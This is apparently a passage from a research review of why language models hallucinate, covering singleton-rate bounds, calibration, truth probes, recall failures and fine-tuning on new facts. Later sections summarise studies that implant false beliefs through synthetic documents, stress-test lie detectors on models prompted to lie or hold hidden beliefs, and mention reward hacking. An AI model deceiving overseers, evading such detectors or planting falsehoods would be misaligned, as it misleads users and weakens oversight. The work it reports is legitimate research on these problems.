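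The *Nature* paper summarises the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread because the singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. In the example with Einstein and Curie, three of the five people are singletons, but the rate is 30%. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model gets the singletons wrong, because the model could memorise them all and make all its errors on people who never appeared in the training data.

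Singleton rates in real training data are harder to determine. Kalai and Vempala imagine that perhaps half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of its statements of this type. They point out that developers also remove duplicates from training data. Adding more text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate, because in many collections that follow a power law, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

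### How a model can avoid the bound

Kalai and Vempala stress that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI's preprint gives a slightly more useful example, a program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows such programs because their $\delta$ is large.

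Suppose the training text answers every question correctly, and a model has learned 80% of the answers. If it gives those answers and says "I don't know" to the rest, it makes no errors. But it abstains 20% of the time and the training text never does, so $\delta=0.2$, which is enough to cancel a singleton rate of 20%.

This model could be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense, meaning that the answers it is 99% sure of are right 99% of the time. The theorem uses a different sense of calibration, which compares the model's output with the training text. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, by which they mean that these models should stop imitating text that always has an answer. Later training can bring this about, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning than before.

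Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to pretraining, but the proof works for any error-free distribution of responses, so it should also cover supervised fine-tuning, with the trainers' chosen examples $q$ in place of $p$. If the trainers answer every question correctly, including those about facts the model never learned, then a model that matches $q$ closely will have to guess when it meets a new question about a fact it never learned, and fine-tuning on correct answers would lead to false statements, as pretraining does.

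Adding "I don't know" responses at random is not much better. If trainers added one abstention for every answer in a dataset, spread evenly over the questions, the singleton rate would fall from 20% to 10%. But a model that copied this pattern would also refuse to answer half the questions it could have answered. Trainers need to add abstentions only for facts the model lacks, so they need a way to identify those facts.

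An uncalibrated model can still hallucinate, for example by always giving the same wrong date. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for a simpler condition within Kalai and Vempala's original framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. Under the framework's assumptions, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

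The main assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If only one in a thousand of them is true and the model can't tell which, nearly everything new it produces will be false. Some of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds weakened as the training set grew, which left open whether enough data would remove the problem. Das and Srivastava show that more data alone can't remove it if the model keeps producing new statements.

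Under this framework, saying "I don't know" doesn't count as a hallucination if the phrase already appears in the training data. The framework's assumption fits birthdays much better than facts that follow a rule, since a model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that sentence. The framework also has no independent standard of truth. If the training text comes from Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination.

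### Invented references and poor models

Made-up books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing cases that didn't exist. The singleton bound doesn't explain these errors well. People publish to be noticed, so most articles appear many times, on personal web pages, CVs, indexes and other articles' reference lists. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, which makes the bound close to zero.

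A model can still make errors when the lower bound is near zero, but the bound doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be unable to represent the facts accurately, even though the data are sufficient. They point out that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

Theorem 1 covers this case too. Let $\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ be the lowest error that a given type of model can reach on the validity quiz with any weights and threshold. Then $2\,\text{opt}(\mathcal G)$ can replace $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ in the bound. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it can't tell whether "her mind" or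 "his mind" should follow. It will be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in the training data.

Letter counting is a more recent example. When the OpenAI preprint's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate in its input. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out in its reasoning, counts the letters reliably. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data, so R1's better approach to the problem probably explains the difference.

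The two causes have different remedies. If a fact is missing from the training data, the model has to abstain or look it up elsewhere. If the fact appears a hundred times and the model still gets it wrong, a larger model, better training, or a database built from the training data alone might help.

### Testing the relationship on films and biographies

The *Nature* paper cites the follow-up experiments in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) as largely confirming the theory. Miao and Kearns call a fact that appears once a "monofact".

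In the first experiments, they trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 training statements and varied how often they repeated each fact. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay below the monofact rate without violating the bound.

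They then raised miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by giving extra weight to some of the training statements. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Giving extra weight to every training statement had no effect, because it left their relative frequencies unchanged.

For the second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with seven attributes such as a birth date, a college and an employer. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, which are older and fairly small models, on samples with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when trained on samples with lower monofact rates.

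In one experiment, T5-small was trained normally at a monofact rate of 27.65% for the first two-thirds of the run, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing a particular person's details stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

The 40% figure shouldn't be taken as typical. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples at the end of training made hallucination worse, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10%. Most of today's chat models are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5. The main hallucination measure also came from free generation, where a model can improve its score by returning to a few facts it has learned well, which is of little use to someone asking about a particular person. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated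 facts too often.

The experiments support the direction of the effects more than the size of the bound. Miao and Kearns say they used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly, since the exact relationship varied a good deal between models and datasets. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, were also the paper's reviewers, so further tests by people with no connection to the theorem would be useful.

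### "Inevitable" in computability theory

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory to reach a broader conclusion. They represent the truth as a computable function $f$ that gives the one correct answer to every possible question. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from $f$.

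Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They list the models, at every stage of training, as $h_0,h_1,h_2,\dots$ and the questions as $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$. They then define the correct answer to each $s_i$ as something other than what $h_i$ answers, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each $s_i$ has to differ from the answers of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

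The proof defines the true answers $f$ after fixing the models' answers. If $h_0$ correctly answers that the symbol for gold is Au, and that question is $s_0$, then $f$ must give a different symbol. The theorem therefore shows that no model can be right in every possible world, not how often a model will be wrong in ours.

Xu and colleagues give some real tasks that a model can't complete. One is listing all strings of length $n$ made from two characters, which for $n=40$ means writing about a trillion strings. A model can instead say that the list is too long. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about $f$ from outside its training examples, such as from a search engine.

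In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and the rest wrongly fails on infinitely many questions, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

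Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough error-free training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like, whatever the truth is. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples. Their formula for the amount of data it needs gives more than $10^{30}$ examples for an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters. They use the program only to show that computability doesn't rule out making hallucination rarer, so when hallucination is a problem in practice, they argue, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm.

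This is a good reply to Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't affect the singleton bound. The two results agree because a training set large enough to cover nearly every question would also have a singleton rate close to zero, though real training sets are far smaller.

"Inevitable" therefore has two different meanings. For Xu and colleagues, it means that every model would be wrong about something in some possible world, and their theorem applies equally to a model that errs once in a billion questions and one that errs half the time. Kalai and Vempala's bound gives a minimum hallucination rate for a particular type of fact, but only for models that imitate their training text closely. Their result is more useful for judging supervised fine-tuning because it identifies something fine-tuning could change, namely whether the model still answers when it doesn't have the fact.

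## What a pretrained model knows and whether it can recognise its own errors

Trainers could start with a model's own probabilities to find out which facts it lacks. If its confidence matches how often it is right, they could make it abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

### Asking a model to rate its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tried several ways of measuring this confidence in Anthropic's pretrained models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. In one, the model answered a question and was then shown the question again with its own answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that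 the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

P(True) can only be calculated for a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know", from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know".

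On new trivia questions, this worked well for the largest model. Given one question it could usually answer and one it couldn't, it gave the first a higher score 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Training on trivia alone carried over unevenly to other tasks, with figures of 93% for arithmetic, 62% for school maths problems and 61% for completing stories. Adding more tasks to the training, including story completion, raised the story figure to 85%.

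P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. So the scores reflected some self-knowledge, but probably also depended a good deal on how hard the questions were in general.

In multiple-choice tests, replacing one option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model that weighs the given answers well can evidently still be bad at rejecting all of them, and rejecting them is closer to what abstention requires.

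### What later training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning when tested on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Before this training, the model's confidence had closely matched its accuracy. The same training improved its performance on TruthfulQA. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the finished model was much better, although OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the later training data. Training can therefore make a model's answers more truthful while making its probabilities less informative.

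Some of the damage to calibration may be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Temperature is a setting that flattens a model's probabilities when raised. At 2.5, a 95% to 5% split between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. The models still gave less probability to their doubtful answers, but all their probabilities were too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that changing the temperature can't fix.

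These models are now of historical interest, and a multiple-choice test reduces the answer to a single letter. In ordinary use, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning, usually with the help of another model. If $\pi_k(x)$ is the share of answers to question $x$ that fall in group $k$, the model's confidence is the share of the largest group:

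$$c(x)=\max_k \pi_k(x)$$

The model is calibrated if, for every level $t$, the largest group is right on a fraction $t$ of the questions where $c(x)=t$. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 of these tests on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, using trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

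Their explanation resembles the argument that cross-entropy keeps $\delta$ small in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. An overconfident model could lower its loss by giving its most likely answers slightly less probability, and pretraining should make such a simple improvement. But to make this adjustment, the model must be able to estimate, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed.

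That condition fails when a model reasons through a maths problem, because it can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school maths. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but it made up well below 100% of the 50 samples.

The explanation also depends on the cross-entropy loss, which preference training and reinforcement learning replace with other objectives. Many of the chat models in the tests were overconfident. SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss, so it should harm calibration less, and a comparison of Mistral-7B versions is consistent with this. The base version and the version with SFT alone were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. This is only one small model, but it suggests that fine-tuning on chosen answers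 need not destroy the signal that abstention depends on.

Good calibration doesn't by itself prevent false statements. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a sign that it hadn't learned the date, but a user who asks once sees only one date, stated as fact. Later training still has to make the model hedge or abstain when its answers vary like this.

### Reading truth from the activations

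Researchers have also looked for a signal inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. To build one, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs each through the model, saves the activations from one layer and fits the classifier to the labels. A linear probe computes

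$$\Pr(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains one weight for each of them, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. If the probe works on statements about subjects absent from its training data, the activations must carry some general information that separates true statements from false ones.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early probe of this kind, using a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it in detail. They trained a separate version on each of five layers in two models with about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. Each probe was trained on statements about five topics and tested on a sixth. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that its accuracy was high.

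*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that in sufficiently large models, a single direction in the space of activations separates true statements from false ones, so a neural network isn't needed to tell them apart. Both probes and causal experiments support this finding. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way that next-token prediction can produce such a direction. They trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false, because telling the two kinds of text apart helped it predict what came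 next. The same incentive can lead a model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Experiments on full-size pretrained models were consistent with the one-layer results.

### Where probes go wrong

A probe may be measuring something that just happens to correlate with truth in its training examples. If it learns from sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", it could succeed by detecting whether the two names usually appear together. It would then misjudge "Paris is not in Japan", which is true even though the names rarely appear together. *Truth is Universal* points out that Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe only on affirmative statements, and that probes trained this way fail on negated ones. But a linear probe trained on both kinds, from a single topic, also works on other topics and on new types of statement, so the failure was partly due to badly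 chosen training examples.

More recent tests have found problems that are harder to fix. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested could not reliably pick out the falsehoods, particularly when separating the same character's right answers from its wrong ones.

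Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. The first test used 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie for a wide range of reasons. All four detectors did better on the more capable models. Cooney then used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Both probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these. Only a detector that used the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had also used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

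Both studies concern models whose outputs differ from what they would normally treat as true. When a model is simply mistaken, it may not contain the right answer for a probe to find, so we can't infer from these results how well a probe would detect a wrong birthday. But the results are a good reason not to use a probe's outputs as truth labels for fine-tuning.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) raises the separate concern that a probe can sort single statements correctly by tracking the model's uncertainty. A model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having the right one. This matters a great deal to anyone hoping to extract more correct answers from a model, but much less for abstention, where trainers need a measure of uncertainty.

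### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find a more specific signal. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into many directions, few of them active at once, so that researchers can try to interpret each one separately. Some of these directions indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing, such as an athlete or a film, as one it can recall facts about.

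Ferrando and colleagues found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the same directions also affected whether the chat model refused to answer. Chat fine-tuning therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. This is among the better evidence that fine-tuning can teach abstention, because it means the examples only have to connect an existing signal from pretraining to the words "I don't know", rather than teach the model the limits of its knowledge from scratch.

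Such a mechanism can fail because recognising a name is different from knowing the fact in question. If refusal is the default and a familiar name switches it off, the riskiest questions should be about people whose names are familiar but about whom the model knows little. For example, a chemist's name might appear in hundreds of reference lists while her birthplace appears nowhere in the training data. If a user asks where she was born, her name may be familiar enough to prevent a refusal, and the model will then guess. To avoid this, the model needs a signal of whether it knows the particular fact, as P(IK) tries to provide, and not only of whether it recognises the name.

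### Right answers that a model never gives

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the model's weights. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact by taking every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer and counting how often the correct one scores higher:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

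The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer or P(True), or from a linear probe on the activations. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a clearly higher $K$ than any score based on the output.

Comparing answers to the same question largely answers the objection about uncertainty, since a general sense that a question is hard doesn't help to rank its answers. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. This example had two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

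Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. The probe gave a higher $K$ than any output score did, for all three models and all four types of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the samples.

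The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled questions of the same four types, while the output scores had no such training. But the facts in the test questions were not in the probe's training data, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%, but a real system wouldn't have that answer. The main obstacle for these facts is getting the model to produce the correct answer.

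### Storage and recall in larger models

Probes require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading systems. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead test storage and recall through a model's answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers give it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and have it complete the sentence, or answer a question in the same context. The fact counts as stored if the model gets either task right in more than half of eight attempts. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it meets the same threshold on four separate questions without the passage. Two ask for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse. For example, one might ask where Oasis played their first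 gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading systems. These two had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet leading models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning first, and 11–12% even with reasoning. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

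Storage is a much bigger problem in smaller models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with a billion parameters, had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Failed recall made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, almost as many as the 99.5% from the most visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Nearly all the models also did worse on reversed questions, but not when the questions came with multiple-choice answers, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

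The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. This can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored even on questions in the original direction alone.

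The more important limitation is the choice of Wikipedia. Developers probably give it priority in pretraining, and even its least visited pages cover fairly prominent subjects. We can therefore infer little from the 95–98% figure for Wikipedia about private birthdays or facts that appear once on an obscure website. Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns facts of that sort, so the two results are compatible.

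### How reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. Because these questions need no chain of deductions, Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

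Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why this works, using three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, half from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. For every model, reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, in some cases nearly doubling it. They found no sign that complex questions benefited more than simple ones.

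Reasoning improves accuracy partly for a reason unrelated to its content. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still well above its level without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less. The extra tokens seem to give the model more computation before it answers, although on SimpleQA Verified the benefit shrank once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

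| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy of a single answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning that states only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last two rows come from a separate simulation, so the comparison with the first two is approximate. The comparison suggests that filler accounts for much of the gain in a single answer. Across many samples, however, filler never performed as well as real reasoning.

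The second cause is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the one it needs. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning, but correctly named Birendra when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This short list provided most of the benefit of reasoning.

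The facts in the list come from the same unreliable memory, so they can be wrong too. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the facts and the final answer. Among attempts at the same question, false facts still made a correct final answer less likely, but the effect was smaller.

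The table's last row shows what could be gained by keeping only reasoning that contains no false facts. The researchers identified the false facts with a model that could search the web. A system with web search could often look up the answer itself, so the result is more useful for guiding training than for answering questions.

### Missing facts and failed recall

When the leading models get widely documented facts wrong, it is now mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Small models often lack the information, as probably do models of any size when the facts are private or barely documented. A wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Letting the model reason before it answers, supplying the original context or offering several possible answers can help to tell them apart, because a model can often recall a stored fact under one of these conditions.

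If a model has not stored a fact, reasoning will not reliably produce it, so the model has to look it up or abstain. If the model has stored the fact, abstaining avoids a false statement but leaves the knowledge unused, and helping the model recall it would be more useful.

Supervised fine-tuning treats a fact that the model has stored but seldom recalls the same way as a fact that was not in its training data, unless the trainers separate the two. Correct answers for both look alike in the training file. Training on the stored fact makes it easier to recall, while training on the new one teaches the model to give an answer that nothing in its weights yet supports.

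## What supervised fine-tuning on new facts adds and what it damages

Trainers can fine-tune a model on text that states a fact the model lacks. The model usually learns to repeat the text, but its ability to answer questions about the fact or use it in other ways depends a good deal on how the text presents it.

### One direction and one wording

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the training sentences always gave the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for others. When the researchers prompted a model with the description of Barrington's film, her name was no more likely to follow than random words. This failure to learn "B is A" from training on "A is B" is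 called the reversal curse.

A model that has learned where a company has its head office may therefore fail to name the company when a user asks which firms are based in Turin. Training on more text doesn't reliably fix this. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one order. Training on reversed copies of the text, with the words within each name kept in their original order, helps.

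The reversal curse also depends on the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which is trained to predict the next token, with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks. GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none correctly. The leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested still did worse on reversed questions.

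Wording matters as well as order. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the others. The models could answer the test questions if the biographies had appeared in many wordings, but could answer hardly any if each biography had appeared in only one. Repeating one sentence is therefore a poor way to teach a fact, even if the model learns to recite the sentence perfectly.

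### Thousands of documents for one fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning takes varied wording much further. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to implant false facts, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then proposed types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and wrote and revised thousands of them. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages help stop the model from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

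The training data are documents rather than prompts with responses, so the method is closer to a small second round of pretraining than to ordinary SFT. It also requires a lot of data, roughly 20 million tokens of synthetic text for a single fact and its background.

Slocum and colleagues measured how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining, which they call belief depth. In one set of tests, they checked whether the model uses the fact when the prompt doesn't mention it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. The model did well on these tests for most facts. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

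Other tests pressed the model to abandon the implanted fact. The researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the fact, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The results depended on how plausible the fact was.

| Type of false fact | Example | Usually survived challenge? | Could a specially trained probe detect it? |
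|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Event before the training data end | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

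The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Direct questions are therefore a weak test of what fine-tuning has achieved.

Longer reasoning didn't correct the implanted facts when Slocum and colleagues allowed Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens of it. In one transcript, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still ended at 450°F. Reasoning can help a model recall stored facts, but here the false fact was stored too.

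For the last column of the table, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, and also used 20 true facts that they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe could not pick out the most plausible falsehoods. Its success with the others doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

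Ordinary truth probes were less informative. They classified most implanted facts as true, but they did the same when the researchers had only put the false fact in the prompt, and the prompted models often abandoned it under pressure. Slocum and colleagues also excluded answers that their judge found ambiguous from the behavioural scores, so a model's score would not show whether it hedged on many questions.

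### The method installs whatever the documents say

Like ordinary SFT, this procedure does not distinguish false claims from true ones. The results for plausible events suggest that a model would readily learn about a real event that happened after its training data end, but it would also readily learn a mistake in the documents. The model's earlier knowledge makes it somewhat harder to teach the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but the errors a trainer is likely to overlook are plausible ones, much more like the golfer's career decision.

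A false fact also does more harm when the model integrates it well. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models on documents about many false facts so that the models would accept any new false fact placed in a marked part of the prompt. They gave one of these models the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, then asked about Apple's own history, which places its founding in California in 1976. The model defended the claim by inventing a Seattle street address and a 2006 rebranding that supposedly explained the confusion. Models trained on documents about a single false fact make up supporting details in a similar way.

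Even after training on thousands of documents, a model may not use what it has learned. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe models that recalled an implanted fact when asked directly but ignored it during a task. For example, documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how the model rewrites TypeScript code. Recall improved when the documents resembled the task more closely, for instance by discussing what the regulators require of TypeScript code. Højmark and Scheurer suspect this is mostly a problem for smaller models.

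*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failure with Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Slocum and colleagues used. The paper's roughly 56,000 documents presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system, as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to keep a model that later learned to reward hack from misbehaving more widely, but they did not. The documents taught something closer to an attitude than a fact, and Slocum and colleagues had tested only isolated facts.

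### Invented things start to look real

Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether implanting one false fact changes how a model judges unrelated things. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The test covered 24 invented names, such as the mineral orrenite, and 24 real names of the same types, such as the mineral olivine.

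Training on false facts made the model much more likely to rate unfamiliar names as real. The original model gave the invented names an average probability of 0.8% of being real. The researchers then trained 25 copies, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact, and in these copies the average rose to 34.3%. The average for the matched real names hardly changed, going from 94.6% to 96.3%, and the average for famous fictional names such as Hogwarts rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%.

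This side effect is worrying for factual anchoring. Ferrando and colleagues found that a chat model's refusals depend partly on whether it recognises a name. If fine-tuning makes unfamiliar names look real, it could weaken the signal that makes the model abstain, although Sutradhar and Roger did not test abstention.

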